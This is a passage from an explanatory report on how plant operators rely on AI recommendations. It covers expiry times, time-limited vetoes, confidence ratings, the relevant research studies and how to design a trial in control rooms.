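Participants were more willing to use the advice when they were busy and when the algorithm was better. But they worked faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true. In every condition, they would have earned more by working faster. Many apparently used the advice but still spent time deliberating. The university's account describes them as averse to using recommendations to decide quickly.

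The busy participants with the better algorithm became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly accepted its choice by default. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the research, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) suggest this happens because busy people serve more customers, and so get more experience of the algorithm and more feedback about it. The apparent effect of time pressure may therefore be partly an effect of practice. Participants in that version generally relied very little on the algorithm, but used it more when told about its benefits.

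The experiment can't clearly separate over-reliance from neglect, because jokes are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Participants made better recommendations with the better algorithm than people did without one, and slightly worse recommendations with the worse algorithm, which suggests that some followed poor advice.

Choosing jokes differs greatly from process control, and customers in a queue wait when a decision is late, whereas recommendations disappear when they expire. The result is still a useful warning to plants with new software. Operators who don't yet know how good the software is may take as long over each decision as they did before, so an expiry time based on faster decisions could cause many recommendations to lapse.

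### Limits of hours instead of seconds

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with time limits closer to those in industry. They gave 40 freelance software developers either one or four hours to build a web application, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the developers' screens and had an AI model classify how they used each tool's output.

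| Response to the AI's output | One-hour limit | Four-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reused it directly | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Rejected it | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Developers with one hour also used the AI more to carry out parts of the task and less to plan. The researchers estimated that, compared with working without AI, the tools saved developers 45% of the steps with the shorter limit and 31% with the longer one, a significant difference. However, neither the share of the code that came from AI (15% compared with 5%) nor the developers' workload ratings differed significantly.

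These results favour the first prediction and suggest that time pressure can matter over an hour as well as a few seconds. But Padmakumar and colleagues did not record whether each piece of output was right, so the extra reuse could reflect over-reliance, and the lower rejection rate could reflect less neglect of correct output. The time limit also applied to the whole project, so individual pieces of advice did not expire.

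The pressure an expiry time creates depends on how much work the operator has to do before it. Suppose a recommendation expires after an hour and a thorough check takes ten minutes. With one recommendation pending, the operator has plenty of time. If eight arrive together, checking them all would take 80 minutes, so the operator can check only six and must either decide on the other two without a check or let them lapse. An alarm flood or a shift handover could create the same pressure with far fewer recommendations.

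For this reason, a plant applying the laboratory results would do better to compare the time operators have with the time they would take without a limit. It can't apply the results by comparing its expiry times with 12 seconds or 4.5 seconds. A one-hour expiry probably creates little pressure on an ordinary day if nearly all operators normally decide within 20 minutes, but it may create a lot if many normally need 50 minutes.

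### A timer and an alert that helped people wait

Information about time can also reduce the urge to act. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports an experiment on remote supervision of automated vehicles. The operator's display indicated how likely a vehicle was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer showed how long it had been stationary, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds.

The researchers sometimes removed the alert, and operators were more likely to intervene without it. The researchers had instead expected operators to miss more vehicles that needed help. They conclude that clear feedback about the system's state reassures operators that doing nothing can be the right response.

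A stationary vehicle may need help, or it may only be waiting for traffic to clear. An operator who knows that an alert will appear after ten seconds has a reason to hold off until then. Without the alert, the operator has to decide how long to wait. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from others.

The experiment tested the alert, not the timer, which apparently stayed on the screen throughout. The timer counted the time since the vehicle stopped, whereas an expiry countdown shows the time left to decide. The abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. The result is modest evidence that a display can help people wait, but it does not show that a countdown would.

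Plant operators often need to wait before acting. After someone opens a valve, the pressure may take several minutes to respond, and a second adjustment in the meantime could overshoot the target. A display could show the time since the change beside the normal response time. For a pending recommendation, it could show that the next laboratory result is due in 15 minutes and that the recommendation remains valid for another 40. An operator unsure about the advice would then know there is time to wait for the result.

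## What happens to a recommendation when its time runs out

An operator who is waiting for a laboratory result or busy with another unit may not decide on a recommendation in time. The software can then cancel the recommendation, as Kelvin's platform does at the expiry time, or leave it open indefinitely. It can also carry out the change unless the operator has objected, which is called a time-limited veto.

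### When nobody responds

An operator's inattention causes a different problem under each design. Suppose software issues 100 recommendations, each with an 80% chance of being correct. As before, carrying out a correct one gains 1,000 and carrying out a wrong one loses 3,000. The operator deals with 50 in time and misses the other 50.

| Design | Result of inattention | Effect of the 50 missed recommendations |
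|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Lost benefit | No gain or loss, but 40 good changes never happen |
| Open indefinitely | Action on stale advice | A loss of 50,000 if someone accepts them all later, when only half are still right |
| Time-limited veto | Unexamined changes | A net gain of 10,000, from 40 right changes and 10 wrong ones |

The veto does best here because the advice is right more often than the break-even rate of 75%. If only 60% of it were right, carrying out the 50 missed recommendations would lose 30,000, and letting them lapse would be better. The break-even rule for accepting unchecked advice therefore also applies to what the software should do when nobody answers.

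However, average accuracy can be misleading, because operators are most likely to miss recommendations when the plant is in trouble and alarms are distracting them, and the software may also be least accurate then. If only 70% of the 50 missed recommendations were right, the veto would lose 10,000, even if 80% of all recommendations were right.

Because inaction can be the riskier choice, a plant could let recommended speed increases lapse but carry out recommended shutdowns unless somebody vetoes them.

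Autodesk's factory software, Fusion Operations, displays on one screen some recommendations that take effect unless a person vetoes them and others that have no time limit. According to Andrade's *Recommended Actions Screen*, the software recommends closing a production order after nine months of data collection. If the order is still open three months later, the recommendation becomes urgent, and after seven more days the software closes the order itself. A recommendation to close an order with no activity for 30 days never becomes urgent, so it waits for a person.

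The software can send a daily alert while urgent actions are pending and another after it has acted, but users have to set up both. When it closes an order that has run too long, it also makes a duplicate so that work can continue, which makes the closure easier to repair than most changes to a physical process.

Recommendations with no expiry time can also remain available after the problem they address has been solved. Red Hat's *Mark recommendations as "applied" or "stale"*, a developers' ticket about software for managing cloud-computing costs, describes recommendations that stayed available after customers had applied them, alongside outdated "current" values. The ticket proposes recording when a customer applied each recommendation and also suggests a "stale" label.

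An operator might accept advice to cut a pump's speed by 5% without realising that a colleague had already done so. If a recommendation stays open for long, the display should at least show its age and put the current reading beside the reading from when the software made the recommendation.

### Calculating an expiry time

How long a recommendation should stay open depends on how quickly it goes out of date. Let p₀ be the chance that it is right when the software issues it, and suppose that this chance falls exponentially with time t:

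p(t) = p₀e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ (tau) is larger for plants that change more slowly. After a time τ, the chance has fallen to 37% of its starting value. Accepting without a check is worthwhile while p(t) is above the break-even probability, p\* = C/(B + C). Setting p(t) equal to p\* and solving for t gives the expiry time:

t = τ ln(p₀/p\*)

With p₀ = 0.9, p\* = 0.75 and τ = 60 minutes, the recommendation should expire after about 11 minutes. These values are illustrative and do not come from a real plant. The next table keeps p₀ at 0.9 and varies p\* and τ.

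| How fast the plant changes | Wrong advice loses as much as right advice gains (p\* = 0.50) | Wrong advice loses three times as much (p\* = 0.75) | Wrong advice loses five times as much (p\* = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| τ = 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| τ = 8 hours | 282 minutes | 88 minutes | 37 minutes |

A plant that changes four times as fast needs an expiry time a quarter as long. The expiry time should also be shorter when errors do more harm. If wrong advice does nine times as much harm as right advice does good, p\* reaches 0.9 and the expiry time falls to zero, so operators should never accept the advice unchecked.

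A recommendation loses much of its value before it expires. In the 11-minute example, accepting immediately gains 600 on average, accepting after five minutes gains about 310, and accepting after 20 minutes would lose about 420. Accepting just before the deadline gains almost nothing, even though it is recorded as on time.

The formula also assumes that the operator does not check the advice. With the perfect check from earlier, which costs 400, the operator should accept advice without checking if its probability of being correct is above about 0.87, and check it first if the probability is between 0.40 and 0.87. In this example, accepting without checking is the best choice for only about two minutes, but checking remains worthwhile for about 49 minutes.

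A plant could therefore require a cross-check after the first few minutes and let the recommendation lapse much later. The check would have to use live data, because saved charts would be as old as the recommendation. The operator would also need to start the check early enough to finish before the recommendation lapses.

Exponential decay suits advice that many small, unpredictable changes could overturn. Other advice becomes outdated at a known time. *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes dispatch software that issues new output targets and prices every five minutes. If advice on running a generator depends on one set of targets, it should expire when the next set arrives, however slowly the generator itself changes.

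Engineers could estimate τ by comparing old recommendations with later plant data. If 90 of 100 recommendations were right when issued and 76 would still have been right ten minutes later, τ is 10/ln(90/76), or about 59 minutes. They would need a separate estimate for each type of recommendation, since advice about a vessel's pressure may go out of date much faster than advice about maintenance.

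### A veto over four simulated aircraft

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) compared a time-limited veto with designs in which operators lost an opportunity if they missed the deadline. Each of the 12 participants supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft with 19 targets to attack. Their average age was 26, and nine were air force officers or trainee officers. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

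Each target had a 10-second window for arming a weapon, then a 20-second window for firing it. Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation.

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended delaying some targets |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action |

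At the first three levels, an aircraft whose operator missed the firing window circled the target until it received new orders. At the super active level, a countdown box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, and the operator could use it to stop the action.

The time during which at least one aircraft was waiting for attention was shorter with the veto design than at any other level, but only the difference from the manual level was significant at the 5% threshold. The other two differences narrowly missed it.

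The gain in overall performance was less clear. In the busier session, participants scored significantly higher at the super active level than at the active level, but not significantly higher than at the manual or passive levels. Participants at the active level had concentrated on rearranging the whole schedule and neglected more immediate tasks, so the higher score at the super active level is weak evidence for a veto.

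The main safety measure was how often aircraft struck targets that new orders had told participants to spare. This happened eight times, seven of them in the busier session. The report's executive summary links the veto design to more of these errors, but its conclusion describes the manual level as the worst. The differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.878), though with three people at each level, even a large difference could easily have gone undetected.

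In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a journal article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto made participants complacent. They think such designs may be unsuitable where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, but more suitable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. The caution is sensible, but these errors hardly support it, since people who fired manually made them too.

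The way participants stopped attacks is also evidence against simple complacency. People at the super active level correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box only five of those times, and otherwise removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants understood the problem and were not just reacting to the box.

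Participants at this level also received higher ratings for understanding the current situation, though not for anticipating what would happen next. These ratings depended partly on how long aircraft waited at targets before the operator noticed them. Automatic firing removes much of that waiting, so the higher ratings may reflect the automation as well as the participants' understanding.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test a level at which the software proposed each attack and waited for approval, as it would in open loop, because they considered it similar to the veto. That level would have provided the most useful comparison for industry. According to Cummings and Mitchell, Ruff and colleagues had tested both approaches in two earlier experiments with simulated aircraft. Waiting for consent gave the best performance in one experiment, and there was no difference in the other.

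### The difficulty of knowing when to intervene

A veto is a form of management by exception, in which a system runs by itself and a person steps in only when something seems to be going wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this role for a proposed air traffic system that would let pilots choose their own routes. Four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher discussed an imagined incident in which an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting near two crossing streams of traffic.

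The controllers could not agree on what to do. Taking control of every approaching aircraft would have overloaded them, while controlling only the nearest few would have left controlled and uncontrolled aircraft mixed together. A general warning would have been little help, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the approaching pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own displays.

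Someone who intervenes early has little evidence to justify the disruption, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to solve the problem. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A computer alarm ties the decision to a fixed threshold, which is typically reached too early or too late.

Experience may not resolve the dilemma either. A controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the problem would have solved itself. After several unnecessary interventions, the controller may start to wait longer, until a close call prompts earlier action again. Similarly, a plant operator who vetoes a change never finds out what it would have done.

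The study is a detailed discussion among six people, with paper-style radar displays and no time limit, so it cannot show how often controllers would intervene too late. But Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report of a similar problem in newly automated steel plants. Supervisors could see little of what the automatic controls were doing, and they often let faults get worse because they were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with an automatic correction.

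A veto countdown makes part of the operator's decision easier because it concerns a specific change and sets a deadline for objecting. But the operator may have no evidence that the change is wrong until after the software has made it. Reversing it then means intervening in a process that is already changing.

Dekker and Woods recommend that automation continuously show how much difficulty it is having, instead of raising an alarm when it reaches its limit. A pressure controller might show that a valve is already 85% open and still opening. An operator could then investigate the cause before the software proposes anything, and be better prepared to judge the proposal.

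Together, the aircraft and air traffic studies suggest that a time-limited veto is most plausible for small, easily reversed changes. The advice should also be right often enough to pass the break-even test when nobody is watching. For changes that could injure someone or destroy equipment, the evidence is far too limited to justify treating an operator's silence as consent.

The veto period also has to be long enough for an operator to notice the proposal, check it and object. Thirty seconds may be enough for someone watching a screen throughout a half-hour session, but an operator who spends 20 minutes helping a colleague in the field would miss the countdown. A plant could start the countdown only after the operator acknowledges the proposal, but it would then need an expiry time for proposals that nobody acknowledges.

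### Why a lapse is hard to interpret

A lapse shows only that nobody accepted or rejected the recommendation in time. The operator may have disagreed with it, been too busy to consider it, never seen it, or agreed and made the change by hand. Disagreement is a reason to examine the advice, while overwork is a reason to send fewer recommendations or allow more time. If operators never saw the advice, the plant needs to change the display.

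Screen records can help explain why recommendations lapsed. Suppose operators accept 60 of 100 recommendations, reject 10 and let 30 lapse. According to the records, nobody opened 12 of the 30, and operators opened another eight and made the recommended changes by hand. Operators therefore followed 68 recommendations, not 60, and the 12 unopened ones are no evidence about the quality of the advice. The other ten are ambiguous because the operators who opened them may have disagreed or been interrupted.

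Operators on Kelvin's platform can leave a comment explaining why a recommendation lapsed, but they do not have to. Some office software offers more specific choices. Cloudera's *Reviewing a Recommendation*, a guide to data-management software, describes the options "Ignore", which prompts the user for a reason, and "Defer", which means the user intends to apply the advice later. Flexera's *Managing Recommendation Statuses* describes a "Snoozed" state for advice on cloud-computing costs. Snoozed advice becomes active again on a date the user chooses.

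A plant could add similar buttons, but its software should recalculate deferred advice before showing it again, so that operators don't see stale advice. Operators dealing with a flood of alarms are unlikely to stop and press "Defer", so recommendations would still expire without explanation most often when the plant is busiest. Supervisors could ask about a few of these at the end of each shift, while operators still remember them.

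Kelvin's guides explain how the platform marks expired recommendations but do not give lapse rates. A rate would be hard to interpret without the expiry time, because a 30% lapse rate could be unremarkable with a five-minute limit but worrying with an eight-hour one. It would also help to know how many recommendations were pending at once and whether an operator was at the screen.

A time-limited veto creates the opposite ambiguity, because operators who don't respond appear to agree. If the software makes 98 of 100 proposed changes without an objection, the operators may have examined and approved all 98, or they may have looked only at the two they stopped. Plant managers who counted all 98 as acceptances could mistake inattention for trust and move the equipment to closed loop because of changes that operators never reviewed.

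## Showing confidence and expiry together, and testing the effect in a plant

When a plant shows operators both a confidence rating and an expiry time, the two may conflict. A low rating is a reason to check a recommendation, but a short expiry time may leave no time to check it.

In the earlier example (a gain of 1,000, a loss of 3,000 and a perfect check costing 400), losing the time to check lowers the average value of a recommendation from 400 to 200 if it is 80% likely to be right, and from 200 to 0 if it is 60% likely. The drop is largest, at 350, when the recommendation is 75% likely to be right. This is the break-even probability, at which accepting and rejecting an unchecked recommendation have the same average value.

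These figures are predictions from a simple model. None of the experiments on confidence ratings or deadlines described above varied both a rating and an expiry time. The closest evidence comes from simulated flying tasks that combined staged alerts with a heavy workload, and those results conflict.

### Why uncertain advice may get the shortest limits

The expiry formula given earlier could make the conflict worse. It sets expiry at the point where accepting advice without checking it stops being worthwhile, so advice that starts with a lower chance of being right expires sooner. The next table uses the same gains and losses for a plant where τ is 60 minutes.

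| Initial chance of being right | Accepting without a check pays for | A check is still worthwhile for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 0.80 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.60 | No time at all | 24 minutes |

A company that applied the formula to every recommendation would give operators four minutes for advice they should check and 14 minutes for advice they can safely accept at once. It would do better to keep the 80% recommendation open for most of the 42 minutes and require a check after the first four.

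The time limit can also make a confidence rating more or less useful. The table compares two sets of 100 recommendations. The first, from the earlier example, has 60 rated "high" and 40 rated "low". The second has 50 at each level.

| Share of advice that is right at each level | Value of the rating with time to check | Value of the rating without time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 52.5% | 6,000 | 36,000 |
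| 95% and 80% | 10,000 | 0 |

In the second set, both levels are above the break-even probability, so an operator with no time to check should accept every recommendation regardless of its rating. An operator with time to check 50 recommendations could use the ratings to choose which ones. A plant therefore can't assume that ratings are most useful when operators are in a hurry.

Another way to reduce the conflict is to give operators more notice when the software is unsure. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for power grids. The AI system sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its proposed action, so that the operator has time to get involved. The drawbacks are that forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead and that operators can attend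 to only a limited number of alarms.

### Why plant records cannot settle the question

Many plants could use their existing records to compare acceptance rates for recommendations with different ratings and expiry times. But these records rarely include what would have happened if the operator had decided differently.

Suppose operators accept 60 of 100 recommendations, and 54 of those turn out to be correct. They reject the other 40, and nobody finds out how many of these were correct. The records would be the same whether the operators had rejected none of the correct recommendations or 43% of them (40 of 94, if all 40 were correct).

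Even the results of accepted advice can be hard to judge. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, discusses this problem for actions that prevent power grid faults. Operators can often prevent the same fault in several ways, so researchers have no single correct answer to compare with the operator's choice.

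Comparisons between expiry times are also misleading if engineers give urgent recommendations shorter limits. Suppose operators accept 90% of urgent recommendations and 60% of routine ones, whatever the limit. If urgent recommendations make up 80% of those with short limits and 20% of those with long limits, the acceptance rates will be 84% and 66%. A manager could conclude that short limits raise acceptance by 18 percentage points when they have no effect.

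Confidence ratings have a similar problem, because software tends to be most confident about easy cases, which operators might judge correctly without any rating. A plant can partly test for this if its platform stores ratings without displaying them, as Kelvin's seems to do with its standard pop-up. If operators already accept more of the highly rated advice when they can't see the ratings, the display cannot be the reason.

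The mix of recommendations can also change over time. As a plant moves its most predictable equipment to closed loop, operators are left with the harder cases, and their acceptance rate may fall even if they judge advice as well as before. Screen records also omit some of the operators' work, such as a phone call to a colleague in the field, and often don't show why a recommendation lapsed.

### What people say about their reliance

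Two related studies by researchers in Italy and the United Kingdom suggest that a plant cannot fully measure how much operators rely on the software just by asking them. Both compared a chatbot with a dashboard for decisions about a simulated factory.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either the chatbot or the dashboard for three increasingly complex tasks. After each task, they rated how likely they would be to act solely on the information they had received.

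Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload, but they were not significantly more willing to rely on it alone than the other managers were to rely on the dashboard. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its answers with another analytical tool.

These ratings measure intentions rather than behaviour. Average accuracy scores fell from 93% on the easiest task to 47% on the hardest with the chatbot, and from 86% to 50% with the dashboard. A manager could score badly by following a wrong answer or by misusing a right one, and a rating of willingness can't be used to tell which happened.

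The smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, found a clearer mismatch between words and actions. Its 20 participants, mostly computer science students, used both a chatbot and a dashboard. When asked which they would choose if confidence mattered, 18 chose the dashboard and two chose both. Yet participants often used the chatbot's answers to finish their tasks while doubting their accuracy.

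When asked about speed, 15 people chose the chatbot, three chose the dashboard and two chose both. An operator with a doubtful recommendation that is about to expire has reason to care about both confidence and speed, but the questionnaire covered each separately, so it doesn't show which would matter more. Neither study counted how often people followed wrong answers, so the size of the gap between stated and actual reliance is unknown.

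### A trial with four displays

A plant could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing whether operators see confidence, expiry time, both, or neither. The recommendations, the evidence and the real expiry times would stay the same across all four displays. If operators who saw the expiry time also had less time to act, the trial could not separate the effect of the display from the effect of the shorter time limit.

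Operators who can't see an expiry time would still be unable to accept a recommendation after that time. Figliè and colleagues used a hidden limit of this kind. They told participants the typical completion time before each task, showed no countdown, and warned them shortly before time ran out. A plant could do the same with all four displays, although the warning would partly reveal the expiry time on the two displays meant to hide it.

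The plant would also have to decide whether to randomise the display by recommendation, operator or crew. If it randomised by recommendation, one display could affect the decisions an operator made with another. In the alien-medicine puzzles, for example, people who had worked with timers seemed to keep the same pace after the timers disappeared. Giving each operator one display for the whole trial avoids this, but it requires more operators, and colleagues in the same control room may see each other's screens. A reasonable compromise is to give each crew one display for two weeks and then another, in random order.

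A plant shouldn't send deliberately wrong advice to operators of live equipment, so this part of the trial needs a simulator. Operators could receive 40 recommendations, 20 rated at 90% confidence and 20 at 60%. For the ratings to be calibrated, two of the 90% recommendations and eight of the 60% recommendations should be wrong. The simulated plant data must contain enough evidence for operators to detect all ten errors.

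Some simulator cases should leave time for a check and others should not, to test the earlier predictions directly. When there is time, operators who see "60%" should check more often and make fewer errors. When there is no time, they should reject all 20 recommendations marked "60%". That would avoid eight losses of 3,000 and give up 12 gains of 1,000, a net benefit of 12,000 compared with accepting them all.

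In the live plant, the trial would use only the software's ordinary advice. This part would show whether any effect found in the simulator lasts through months of routine work. Engineers should simulate the likely results of a random sample of rejected and lapsed recommendations, without knowing which display the operator saw.

The researchers would need to record at least four things.

| Measure | What to record |
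|---|---|
| Checks | Data the operator opened, calls to colleagues, and whether the operator can report a key reading afterwards |
| Acceptance | Separate rates for right and wrong advice |
| Lapses | Whether the operator opened the recommendation or made the change by hand |
| Process results | Production, quality, alarms and time spent outside operating limits |

Asking operators to report a reading may prompt them to check more carefully next time. The researchers should therefore ask only occasionally, or save the question for the final simulator case.

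### How many operators the trial needs

Consider only the simulator comparison between operators who see confidence ratings and operators who do not. Suppose operators without ratings accept 40% of wrong advice, close to the 43% in the first life-support experiment, and the plant wants to be able to detect a fall to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions in each group is

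n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

However, decisions by the same operator are not independent, because some people accept more wrong advice than others. If each operator makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the plant must multiply n by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each operator in the simulator receives ten wrong recommendations, so if ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs about 417 decisions, which requires 42 operators per group and 84 in total. The 0.2 is an assumption that the plant should check in a pilot. If ρ were 0.4, the total would be 138 operators.

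Adding cases is a poor substitute for adding operators. Doubling the number of wrong recommendations to 20 per operator reduces the number of operators needed only from 84 to 72. Ten operators who each judged 42 wrong recommendations would produce 420 decisions, but these would provide only as much information as about 46 independent ones.

A trial could test both features at once with the same 84 operators, 21 per display, if the effect of showing confidence doesn't depend on whether the expiry time is also shown. Detecting a 15-point difference in that effect between displays with and without the expiry time would take about four times as many operators, or 336.

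If every operator used all four displays, the study would need far fewer operators, because the researchers could compare each person's results across displays. With five wrong recommendations under each display, about 50 operators might be enough. This assumes that the displays affect everyone by a similar amount and that habits from one display don't carry over to the next. To keep the same share of wrong recommendations, each operator would have to judge 80 in total, which could take several days.

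### Evaluations in power grid control rooms

Few control rooms can spare 50 operators for a study, and the published evaluations of AI advice for power grids have involved far fewer. These evaluations mostly cover whether operators can use a tool and how they feel about it.

Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested an early prototype in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The prototype recommended ways to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment unexpectedly failed. The only participant, an engineer with experience at several power utilities, worked through six scenarios both with and without the tool, in trials of about ten minutes.

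The researchers recorded his heart rate, the time he took and the number of actions, and gave him trust surveys and an interview after the trials. He was slightly faster without the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. He often disregarded the recommendations, which partly explains why the tool made so little difference. The article does not report how many of the disregarded recommendations were correct, so it is unclear whether he should have followed them.

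One participant can't show how operators in general would respond, but he did reveal some practical faults. The tool identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name, so he would have had to translate the advice before using it. Some recommendations also departed from normal operating practice. Fixing problems like these before a larger trial would help a plant avoid mistaking confusion about labels for distrust of the software.

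The laboratory's methodology article also describes a measure that would suit a larger trial. It adds up how far each part of the grid is outside its operating limits after the operator has acted. Researchers can use it to score any solution, including one the software did not recommend.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, has put an AI tool called GridOptions into a working control room. The tool recommends ways to prevent overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead. It presents several strategies, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both over-reliance and neglect.

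*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in using the tool | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The success score came from 11 small tasks, such as finding the right table or drawing. Four operators completed all of them without help, and nobody failed any. This is good evidence that the operators can navigate the tool, but the score does not measure the quality of their decisions. The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first part.

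Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include cases where the AI gave a poorer solution, and suggest doing so in future research. The claim that GridOptions reduces over-reliance therefore remains untested. Even a study that gave all eight operators ten wrong recommendations each would provide only 80 decisions. With the design effect of 2.8, these would be equivalent to about 29 independent decisions, so TenneT would probably need to work with other grid companies to get a precise answer.

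AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, could bring such companies together. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems, and has protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns to produce the results.

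The progress report gives no results from operators, and these may take some time to appear. In a presentation in *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, scheduled the integration of the software's components for April 2026 and further releases up to March 2027. One component predicts when an AI system is about to fail, and operators could use this prediction much like a confidence rating. The validation campaigns could randomise whether operators see it and include some advice that the researchers know to be wrong. This would measure over-reliance directly, which neither of the two earlier grid evaluations did.
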